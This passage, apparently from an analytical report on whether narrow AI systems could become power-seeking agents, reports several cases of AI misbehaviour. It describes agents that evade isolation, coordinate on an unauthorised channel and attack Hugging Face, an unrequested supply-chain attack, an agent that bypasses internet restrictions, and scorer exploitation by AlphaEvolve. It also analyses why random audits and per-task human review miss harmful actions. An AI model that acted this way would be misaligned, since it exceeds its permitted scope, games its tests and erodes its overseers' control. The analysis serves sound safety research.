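Later researchers have tried replacing Cicero's specialised parts with a general language model. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model trained to choose orders one unit at a time outplayed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. That percentage is an estimate based on how much hardware Meta used, and the games did not allow negotiation, so the result covers only tactical play.

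In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), general models played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, but between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Instructions also mattered a great deal. One small model went from winning three games in ten to winning nine when its prompts told it to attack instead of holding still.

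The same team tested persuasion by starting Turkey with six enemies and telling the model playing it to win them over. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. All six enemies were copies of one small model, though, so the result may reflect that model more than persuasion in general. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that in a contest between leading models, the most successful ones also lied to other players and betrayed them. Unlike Cicero, these models did so without a separate planner.

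Even so, language models use a different mix of negotiating tactics from humans. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found this in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* by sorting messages into eight tactics, such as building rapport, apologising and discussing moves. Further training on human games brought the models closer to the human mix. None of these experiments tested a general model against strong human negotiators, so they do not show whether one could now match Cicero's record in the league.

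### The Virtual Lab and its successors

In the Virtual Lab, language models decide which protein to study and what to do with the answer, which AlphaFold cannot do. Swanson, Wu and colleagues described the system in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025). Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that can attach to a target such as a virus.

A human researcher set the goal of finding nanobodies that attach to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One language-model agent acted as principal investigator, setting agendas and drawing conclusions. Others acted as specialists, such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert, and another acted as a critic, looking for errors. The agents held meetings by exchanging text, with occasional guidance from the human.

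The agents chose nanobodies over full-sized antibodies, and decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones. They also chose the software tools and wrote much of the code that connected them. A language model trained on protein sequences suggested mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each altered nanobody would fit the virus, and Rosetta, a physics-based program, refined the results. A weighted score then ranked the candidates.

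The process produced 92 designs for people to make and test. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of such systems, counts two with improved binding to recent SARS-CoV-2 variants. One, an altered form of the nanobody Nb21, gained the ability to bind to the variants JN.1 and KP.3. The other, based on the nanobody Ty1, gained the ability to bind to JN.1. People did the laboratory work, and binding to a virus in a test is a long way from treating a patient. A commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, therefore goes too far in saying that such systems can "autonomously generate and validate functional therapeutic molecules".

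The language model nevertheless took over work that scientists using AlphaFold have to do themselves. At the third stage of the drug project described earlier, people had to choose the candidates and run the other software, whereas here agents did most of both. The agents could not control the physical stages, and having them call the separate tools did not make those tools more accurate.

A newer system, SAGA, also changes how it judges its own designs. A scientist usually gives a design program a formula for scoring candidates, and the program may find some that score well but fail in the laboratory. SAGA's agents revise the formula as they work. According to *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), three of 24 nanobodies SAGA designed attached to their target. The best had a dissociation constant of 300 nanomolar, the concentration at which it would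 occupy half of the available targets. Antibody drugs often bind a hundred or more times as tightly.

The rates of three in 24 and two in 92 are not comparable, because the Virtual Lab was trying to give existing nanobodies new abilities. The "goal-evolving" agents rewrote a measure of success, but people still set the purpose, which was to find a nanobody that attaches to a chosen target. Rewriting the measure is useful when the original was a poor guide to that purpose, but it would be a problem if the agents drifted towards a measure that was merely easier to satisfy.

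### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe the method in *AlphaEvolve* (2025):

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scorer that runs any version of the program and returns a number.
2. The system picks some of the best versions so far and shows them to a language model, Google's Gemini.
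3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. The scorer runs the new version.
5. Versions that score well join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

Gemini's knowledge of programming and mathematics makes its changes far more likely to work than random ones. The scorer makes up for Gemini's unreliability, because a bad change wastes only one test. This arrangement works for any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, but for few others.

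One of AlphaEvolve's results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64, and one based on Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery takes 49. Programs can apply such a method repeatedly to larger matrices by treating blocks as single entries. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of this would need (48/49)^5, or about 90%, of the multiplications in Strassen's method.

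AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

That last result is a small case of what Bostrom called intelligence amplification, because the system helped to train the model it depends on. The effect is far from an intelligence explosion. Halving the training time would take 69 separate improvements of 1%, and the easiest ones probably come first. Google's engineers also chose the operation to improve and decided whether to use the result.

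Later systems have applied the method more widely. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on some, but it was also very good at finding mistakes in the scorers. When one scorer treated nearly equal distances as equal, AlphaEvolve put several points almost on top of each other, exploiting a flaw in the specification much as the hide-and-seek agents had exploited one in their simulator. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind that needs far fewer attempts.

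The goal stays fixed in all of these systems because the scorer is a separate program and the search does not represent changing it as an option. AlphaEvolve also does not plan much. It keeps programs that score well, without predicting any effects of a new scheduling rule beyond its score. Gemini encodes a lot of information about data centres and the companies that own them, but the search uses that information only to write better code.

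### General agents in 2026

In the three earlier combinations, engineers had to decide which part would do what. In the general agents of 2026, one language model provides the planning, the knowledge of the world and the special skill, and software gives it access to a computer. The most important skill here is hacking, which is on Carlsmith's list.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring it to taking it over. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that, with a fixed amount of computation, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026, AISI reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed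 all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, using more computation. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

Those tests measured what agents can do when told to attack, but a later one showed that they may also attack without being told to. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task, through software those targets relied on. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3%.

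In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

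On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. It moved to contain them and later paused part of its training for two weeks.

Other cases suggest this was not an isolated event. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes intrusions into real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

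Language-model agents had already tampered with a chess game in Palisade's 2025 experiment. The agents in the Hugging Face case were similarly looking for a way to succeed outside the task as its designers understood it, but they had the skill to break into a real company and an action space that reached it.

### Comparing these agents with Carlsmith's conditions

**Advanced capability.** These agents have the strongest case of any system discussed so far for meeting the first condition, because of their hacking ability. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Carlsmith counts many smaller systems working together as one, so several hundred agents attacking at once could qualify even if no single agent would. The agents also work continuously and can share findings within seconds.

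It is not yet clear whether these agents outperform the best humans. AISI's simulated network had no active defences, and neither AISI's results nor the Hugging Face attack provides a direct comparison with an expert human team facing the same defences. The agents might also lose to opponents who have studied them, as KataGo did. But Carlsmith deliberately sets his threshold low, and an agent that can take over an undefended company network unaided is already near it.

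These agents meet the second condition, agentic planning, about as clearly as Stockfish does, although nobody programmed a search into them. Each step of a network attack depends on what earlier steps revealed, and the agent behaves much as one would expect if it were trying to complete the attack. The objective usually comes from a prompt or a test, which Carlsmith allows.

What the objective becomes in practice is much less certain. At Hugging Face, "do well on this test" and "find out how the scorer works" led to the same actions for a while, but the second led the agents to act in ways their developers did not intend. It is also unknown how long such an aim would last beyond the task that produced it. Cicero's aim ended with each game, but an agent that leaves notes for others can pass its aim on.

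Strategic awareness, the third condition, is the hardest to judge. A leading language model can answer both of Carlsmith's test questions, about having more computing power and about stopping people from turning it off. No chess engine, trading program or version of Cicero could represent either question. But Carlsmith requires a system to use such knowledge when it plans, and answering the questions does not show that it does.

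The incidents provide partial evidence. The Hugging Face agents treated access to someone else's computers as a means to an end, and they coordinated through a channel that their developers had not approved. Both behaviors involve gaining a form of power, in Carlsmith's sense, over a real environment. But METR's explanation is narrower: the agents were mainly trying to understand a scorer. If so, they may have sought information without representing what control over Hugging Face would let them do later, or how people would respond.

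Researchers could investigate this by varying what the agents gain from extra access. If agents sought it only when it could affect their current score, the narrow explanation would look right. If they also took access that was useless for the task but would help them keep running, they would be planning with a model of their own situation. The published accounts do not show which of these is true of the agents of July 2026.

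## Whether a set of narrow systems can amount to an agent

Cicero, the Virtual Lab and the hacking agents of 2026 all had a planner or a general language model at their centre. It is less clear whether a system can be an agent when every part is narrow. If enough narrow systems could together form an agent, showing that each one is harmless would not show that the collection is harmless.

### Three programs on one computer

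Suppose someone installs the chess engine Stockfish, the structure predictor AlphaFold 3 and a share-trading program on one computer and lets them exchange files. There are six ways for one program to pass something to another:

| From | To | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | AlphaFold 3 | A chess move is not a protein sequence, so AlphaFold 3 has nothing to predict. |
| Stockfish | Trading program | Stockfish's assessment of a position is a number, so the trading program could read it as data, but it says nothing about share prices. |
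| AlphaFold 3 | Stockfish | Atomic coordinates are not a chess position, so Stockfish would report an error. |
| AlphaFold 3 | Trading program | A prediction that a company's drug fits its target badly might help to forecast the share price, but only if someone retrained the trading program to use it. |
| Trading program | Stockfish | Profits could pay for more processors, which would deepen Stockfish's search, but the program can only place orders for shares. |
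| Trading program | AlphaFold 3 | Profits could pay for experiments to check the predictions, but the program has no way to commission one. |

Some of these connections could be useful, but a person would have to notice them and build them. The programs do affect one another by sharing a machine. If Stockfish occupies every processor, the trading program reacts late and loses money. But Stockfish searches only chess positions, so it can't exploit this effect.

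Nothing in the bundle selects a goal, either. Dividing the processors sensibly among the programs would require comparing the value of a won chess game, an accurate protein structure and $100 of profit, and none of the programs has a scale for that. The operating system divides the processors by fixed rules about turns and priorities, regardless of what each program achieves.

### Adding a coordinator

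The simplest coordinator is a script, a fixed list of instructions. Every night it could send AlphaFold 3 the drugs that companies have announced and pass the results to a retrained trading program. The script connects two skills, but its author chose the goal and found the connection, and the script stops if AlphaFold 3 breaks.

Now replace the script with a language model, and tell it to make as much money as it can in a year. It can give each program a task and read the result, so it might:

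1. read a company's announcement about a new drug
2. ask AlphaFold 3 how the drug fits its target
3. conclude that the drug probably won't work and that the shares cost too much
4. tell the trading program to sell them
5. check the profit and decide what to try next.

The system now has a single objective and chooses sub-tasks by how much it expects them to contribute to it, although no program has become better at its own job. If AlphaFold 3 breaks, the coordinator can look for another predictor or another way to trade. It also has a reason to shut Stockfish down, because chess earns nothing and the other programs could use the processors. The original bundle could not treat computing power as a means to an end.

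In this version, the language model is the agent and the other programs are its tools, so the example does not show that narrow systems can add up to an agent. It could show that only if the coordinator itself consisted of parts that do not plan.

### A planner whose parts do not plan

Carlsmith describes a system of this kind. Suppose a company wants to automate the long-term planning that its chief executive does. It could use several separate modules:

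- One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings.
- One generates plans that the first module predicts will lead to high earnings.
- One predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
- One breaks a plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to further systems.

Suppose the modules consider three plans and reject any with less than a 90% chance of approval:

| Plan | Predicted gain in earnings | Predicted chance that the judges approve |
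|---|---|---|
| Raise prices by 3% | $20 million | 96% |
| Buy the main supplier | $60 million | 91% |
| Secretly fix prices with a rival | $90 million | 4% |

The company buys its supplier. None of the modules is trying to raise earnings by legal means, but the whole system behaves as though it were, which is enough for Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning. He stresses that engineers deliberately designed the system to plan. If they removed the module that predicts the judges' view, the system would fix prices, even though the other modules were unchanged.

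Stockfish has a similar structure. The engine plans because a search combines the code that lists legal moves with the network that scores positions, though neither part plans on its own.

The earnings module has only one task, but to do it well it needs a broad model of the world, including customers, competitors, regulators, and what the company could do once it controlled its supplier. The system's strategic awareness comes largely from that model. Stockfish, AlphaFold 3 and a trading program could not provide that awareness, however they were connected. Carlsmith's example therefore shows that single-task modules can form a strategically aware planner if at least one of them models the wider world.

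The more plans the second module generates, the more likely it is to find one that the other modules wrongly rate highly, such as an agreement that looks legal in summary but that the judges would reject if they saw the details. The company could then break the law without any module representing that as an aim. AlphaEvolve exploited faulty scorers in a similar way.

Carlsmith also thinks that complicated interactions between modules could produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. He puts more weight on the usefulness of agent-like systems, because many jobs people want to automate involve strategic planning. But he warns that a machine may not need the abilities a person would use for the same task, and he thinks predictions about which abilities a task requires have a poor record.

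### Specialised systems that do plan

Carlsmith separately considers limiting a planner's skills to one kind of work. The system would still plan and understand power, so it would not be narrow in the way that Stockfish is. His example is a system skilled at a particular kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It might be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and it seems much less dangerous. People could predict and correct it more easily, and it would have more reason to cooperate with them because it would be less able to gain power by itself.

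The commercial case for specialisation is mixed. A phone's camera and torch are worse than the best separate ones, but people carry phones because one device is more convenient than several. Separate AI assistants for email, scheduling and travel would have a similar drawback, because they would have to coordinate with each other. For jobs with little training data, such as designing a railway system, it may be best to train a general system first and specialise it afterwards.

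Carlsmith thinks a specialised planner can still be dangerous. A planner good only at hacking and copying itself could spread widely, and one good at science could design a virus. A well-coordinated set of specialists could also act as a general agent. How much specialisation reduces the risk therefore depends on the skill and on what the specialist can connect to. Even a system specialised in cancer research might be less safe than it sounds, since the drug-discovery software that Urbina and colleagues tested needed little change to propose toxic molecules.

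### General capability as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI could become able to do almost anything without a general agent. He calls the result "comprehensive AI services", and his argument has three main steps:

1. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Each of these is a service.
2. Developing a new AI service is also a set of tasks, and AI can automate more and more of them.
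3. A collection of services that can produce any new service on request has general capability, even if each service does one bounded task and then stops.

Translation is his example of a service that could be superhuman and safe. A translation system would benefit from knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but if its developers trained it only to translate well and efficiently, it would use that knowledge only for translation. On this view, the earnings module in Carlsmith's company is harmless by itself, and the danger comes from connecting it to modules that search for plans and carry them out.

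Drexler rejects the common assumption that a group of highly capable AI systems would behave as a single agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' objectives into one, and self-interested agents often reach results that are worse for all of them than some alternative. A user can have one system criticise another's proposal. Engineers can also control what information each system receives, which limits what it can pass on to the others.

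He adds that a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, can't negotiate or adapt its behaviour to help another system. This safeguard is incomplete, because the pricing programs that learned to collude had acquired a rule for punishing a rival that undercut them, and freezing the programs after training would preserve it.

Drexler shows that a set of services need not be an agent, but not that it never will be. He accepts that people could build agents out of services and that agent-like behaviour could arise by accident. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, partly because advanced services would make them easier to build. His more controversial claim is that general agents would offer little of practical value that services could not.

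### Why tools might become agents

Gwern Branwen disputes that claim in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay is mainly a response to an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, but its argument also applies to Drexler's services. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool works out the best action and shows it to the user, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent works out the best action and takes it.

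Branwen argues on economic grounds that the human step becomes a greater disadvantage as the machine improves. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, improving the machine cannot speed up the process by more than a factor of 1/h. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Dropping the approval saves only 10% of the time. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, its part takes 5.4 seconds, and dropping the approval makes the whole process about 12 times as fast. A company will find it hard to keep the approval step once its competitors have dropped theirs.

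Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, players let the engine propose moves and chose among them. Branwen reports that from about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that the human contribution has shrunk largely to preparing openings.

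Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which parts of an input to examine and how long to think will learn more than one that cannot. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to imitate human moves and then became stronger by playing. Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

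This second argument proves less than the first. It assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it leaves out the consequences of the agent's mistakes. Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside a computation or a training process, and a program can choose its own training examples without pursuing any aim in the outside world. AlphaGo was an excellent planner but had no strategic awareness. The argument is a good reason to expect more systems that choose actions, but a weaker reason to expect systems that seek power.

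*Tools want to become agents* describes a more direct route. If people ask a powerful tool for the best plan, it should consider every resource they have, including the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act. It could recommend this without wanting freedom, and its users would still have to agree.

### How the predictions have fared

Branwen's essay predicts that developers will turn tools into agents because customers prefer agents, while Drexler's report predicts that bounded services will provide most of the value. By 2026 the leading AI companies were investing heavily in agents, as Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this investment to user demand. The site campaigns against building superintelligence, so it is not neutral, but its explanation fits the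 products companies sell.

Drexler's prediction about specialisation has been less accurate. He argued that efficient training would remove abilities a system didn't need, so a good translation system would be unable to plan a vehicle's path. Today a single language model can translate, write programs and break into a computer network. Training on broad text turned out to be an efficient way to obtain many skills at once, as Carlsmith suggested it might.

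But agents have not replaced services. AlphaFold still handles one query at a time, and the Virtual Lab's agents used it as a service. The Bank of England's survey of British finance also found that fully autonomous AI was rare. Branwen uses fast trading as a leading example of why firms remove people, but trading firms removed them only from individual trades and kept them in charge of capital and risk limits. Agents and services have both spread, often inside the same product, so the evidence favours both Branwen's view that people will build general agents and Drexler's view that much valuable work can go on without them.

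### The patchwork hypothesis

An agent might also arise in a network that nobody designed as a whole. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues for what it calls the patchwork hypothesis, that AGI may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it.

One example is a group of AI agents producing a financial report. Agent A receives the request and has agent B find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone.

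Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to favor networks of specialized agents, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, fewer will be connected and general capability will arrive later. A better coordinating program could also make general capability appear suddenly, or agents might hire one another without a central coordinator.

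The researchers say that their proposals concern a future network, not today's. One of their premises has also weakened since they wrote. They noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most METR's tests can measure. As single agents improve, fewer tasks will require a network of them, although a network may still be cheaper.

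The Hugging Face attack supports only part of the hypothesis. It showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend. But the agents were general, each with broad knowledge and hacking skill, so the attack does not show that a network of narrow systems can become generally capable.

A patchwork with general capability would not necessarily plan, either. In the financial example, a user supplies the objective and the work stops when the report is finished. A market of such agents could perform every kind of task without having a goal of its own, much as a stock exchange processes a great deal of information without one. A company is different because its directors set objectives and change course when results disappoint them. Tomašev and colleagues expect both market-like and company-like arrangements, and the company-like one is much closer to Carlsmith's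 idea of an agent.

The researchers also consider networks that include people. If the AI agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow tasks or physical work, they still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Including people in a network therefore doesn't guarantee that they control it.

### When human approval constrains the whole

Carlsmith makes the same point about modules. Having people perform some sub-tasks can be a useful check, but if their work does not meaningfully constrain the system, it may not matter whether a person or a machine does it.

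Approval works best for decisions that are rare, important and slow. In the chief executive example, directors would lose little by spending a week considering whether to buy the supplier. Drexler expects leaders to keep such decisions for themselves, because the quality of a strategy matters more than the speed of choosing it, and because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Branwen's argument about delay is much weaker here than in fast trading.

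Human approval works badly for large numbers of small actions. A reviewer with 1,000 sub-tasks to approve in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Checking a random 5% would allow more care, but the chance of catching at least one of k harmful actions is then 1 − 0.95^k. That is 64% if the system takes 20 harmful actions but only 5% if it takes one, so random checks offer little protection against a single disastrous action.

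A reviewer who approves each module's work separately can also miss what the modules do together. Suppose the automated company splits a price-fixing scheme into ordinary tasks. One module collects a rival's published prices, another updates the company's prices every hour, and another ends discounts whenever the rival does. A reviewer who saw only one of these tasks would have no reason to object. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, identifies the same gap between checking each agent and ensuring that the whole system is safe.

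Showing the reviewer the whole plan helps only if the description is complete. Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out a drawback people would care about or present the plan in the most attractive way. Reviewers may also check less as they come to trust the system.

Tomašev and colleagues propose controls at the boundary between the agents and the outside world. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check the agents' code, payments and messages before any of these could affect real systems. A boundary like this already protects drug research, because a molecule designed on a computer doesn't exist until someone makes it. A hacking agent is harder to contain, as the Hugging Face attack showed, because any command it runs might open another way out.

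## Which missing property keeps narrow systems below the threshold

Most narrow systems fall below Carlsmith's capability threshold because their task brings little power or is only one step in a task that does. This only partly explains why they are safe, because a system above the threshold would also have to make plans and understand power to be an APS system.

| System | Superhuman at | Power the skill grants | Plans? | World model covers | Can act on |
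|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, Leela | Chess | Almost none | Yes | The board | Chess moves |
| AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero | Go, with exploitable gaps, and some other games | Prestige for the owner | Yes | One game at a time | Moves in that game |
| Pluribus | Six-player poker | Some money for the owner | Yes | Cards and bets | Folding, calling, raising |
| AlphaStar, OpenAI Five | A restricted form of Dota 2 (OpenAI Five only) | Publicity | Unsettled | One video game | Orders to its own units |
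| MonoRace | Speed around a known course | Some military advantage for the owner | Probably not | A drone and the gates | Four motors |
| AlphaFold | Shapes of most single proteins | Faster research for everyone | Apparently not | Molecules | Coordinates and confidence scores |
| Trading programs | Speed and consistency | Money for the firm | Some do | Prices, orders and holdings | Market orders |
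| Cicero | Tactics in Diplomacy | None | Yes | One board game and how people talk during it | Orders and messages |
| The Virtual Lab | Protein structure, through AlphaFold | Faster research for the owner | Yes | Whatever its language model learned from text | Software tools |
| AlphaEvolve | Some problems that a program can score | Savings for the owner | Barely | Code and mathematics, through Gemini | Changes to one program |
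| General agents (2026) | Possibly hacking | Access to other people's computers | Yes | People, companies and computers, among much else | Almost any command |

### Testing each explanation

If narrow systems are harmless only because they lack one particular property, any system with that property would be dangerous, so one harmless system that has it would refute the explanation. Five properties are plausible candidates.

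Chess and Go bring little power, and the low value of such tasks explains why most narrow systems are below the capability threshold. It does not explain why a system above the threshold might still be safe. Trading programs earn real money, yet nobody expects one to seize power. Present trading programs are probably below the threshold too, but even one above it could have information only about prices, which might keep it safe.

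A lack of agency explains even less, because AlphaGo and most of the other systems in the table plan. Narrow systems meet Carlsmith's second condition, agentic planning, more often than his other conditions.

The size of a system's action space is a poor measure of what it can do. A driverless car has few controls but can kill people, and Stockfish would be harmless even if someone connected it to a command line. Risk depends on what the outputs can cause and whether the system can work out those effects.

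Generality alone does not make a system dangerous. Early versions of ChatGPT could translate, write programs and give advice, but they were no good at any task that would let them take power. A narrow system might also be dangerous, like Carlsmith's example of a planner good only at hacking and copying itself.

The last candidate is the lack of a broad world model. The game, protein and trading systems all lack one, so none of them is a counterexample. ChatGPT is a counterexample because it had learned a great deal about companies, governments and computers from text, and this knowledge alone did not make it a threat.

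Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that they apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that choose actions, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Language models can learn from ordinary text the broad kind of world model that strategic awareness requires because, as Zhu points out, text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, whereas records of Go games contain no such descriptions.

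### Why harmless systems are weak evidence

The counterexamples show that no single property makes a system dangerous. Most narrow systems lack several of these properties at once, so the counterexamples don't show which missing property keeps a particular system safe. It would be a mistake to conclude that such a system needs only one of them to become dangerous.

Five yes-or-no properties allow 32 combinations, and on a rough reading the table contains only about six of them. Generality and a broad world model are especially hard to separate, because the Virtual Lab and the general agents have both, AlphaEvolve has some of each through Gemini, and the other systems have neither.

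The most informative narrow system is a market maker that sets its prices by predicting their results. It plans, earns money, and affects the real economy through its orders. It has three of the five properties but is still not a candidate for taking over, probably because it lacks the other two.

A better test would change only one property. Giving the market maker more capital would let it trade more, but it would still consider only trades. Malmqvist's tic-tac-toe test, in which language models proposed tampering with the game, is evidence that the broad world model matters most. But the test doesn't isolate that property, because a language model is also far more general than a chess engine.

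### Two ways of grading AI agents

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on four properties:

- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A simulation counts for least, and the physical world for most. An agent that affects the world only through people falls in between.
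- Goal complexity runs from a single, direct goal to many sub-goals that the agent has to balance and put in order. At the top level, an agent can also create its own goals.
- Generality runs from one task, with no transfer even to similar ones, to every kind of mental task that humans perform.

They score four systems, including Waymo's driverless car and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with access to software tools.

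| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score Waymo at least as high as Claude on every property except generality. They do not add up the scores, but Waymo's total would be 14 and Claude's 13. Yet a more capable Claude is a much more plausible candidate for taking power than a more capable Waymo. Together, high autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity are therefore not enough to put a system over the threshold for catastrophic risk.

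Some of the scores depend on debatable judgements. AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it acts only in a simulated game and cannot change the rules. But an agent with comprehensive control of a simulated environment scores 3 under the scheme, and the paper describes AlphaGo as having complete mastery of its domain. If that mastery counts as comprehensive control, AlphaGo would tie with Claude.

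In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A later chapter, *Engineering the future*, gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly intelligent. Aguirre considers these the least problematic kinds of AI. He expects systems with two of the properties to be more useful but riskier, and he would not allow anyone to build a system with all three.

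Aguirre's table of AI types shows how hard generality is to define. It lists AlphaFold as narrow but MuZero as general-purpose. For MuZero, as for AlphaZero, "general" describes the training method better than the narrow systems it produces.

Neither scheme has a separate grade for strategic awareness. Aguirre splits its components between two of his properties. He counts world-modelling towards intelligence, and he counts planning and the ability to reason about oneself towards autonomy. The closest property in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme is generality, which doesn't require a system to know anything about its own situation.

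The schemes also pay little attention to which skill a system has. Aguirre would put an autonomous program that is superhuman only at hacking in the same region as a driverless car, with high autonomy and intelligence but low generality. Carlsmith's conditions would separate the two, because his power-granting tasks include hacking but not driving. This is a serious advantage of Carlsmith's approach for judging whether a narrow system could take power.

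### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Generality and a broad world model may occur together for a reason. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain assumptions an agent cannot achieve a wide range of long goals without learning how its environment works. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two possible actions
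- the chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes over time
- the agent can get from any state to any other
- the agent sees the full state and does not choose actions at random.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must also be reasonably competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent.

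The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its choices. Suppose a button opens a door with some unknown probability, and an examiner asks a robot to press it ten times. The robot succeeds if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first raises its right arm and the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent raises the arm that goes with the likelier result. If it raises the right arm for every k up to 6 and the left from 7 onwards, the examiner can infer that the door probably opens about 70% of the time, without pressing the button or looking inside the robot.

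If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the estimate's error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The next table gives this limit in percentage points.

| Depth of goals | P = 50%, δ = 0.1 | P = 50%, δ = 0.5 | P = 0.1%, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 33 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.15 |

Longer goals require a more accurate model, even from an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could. But in the last column, the possible error is always larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

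Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

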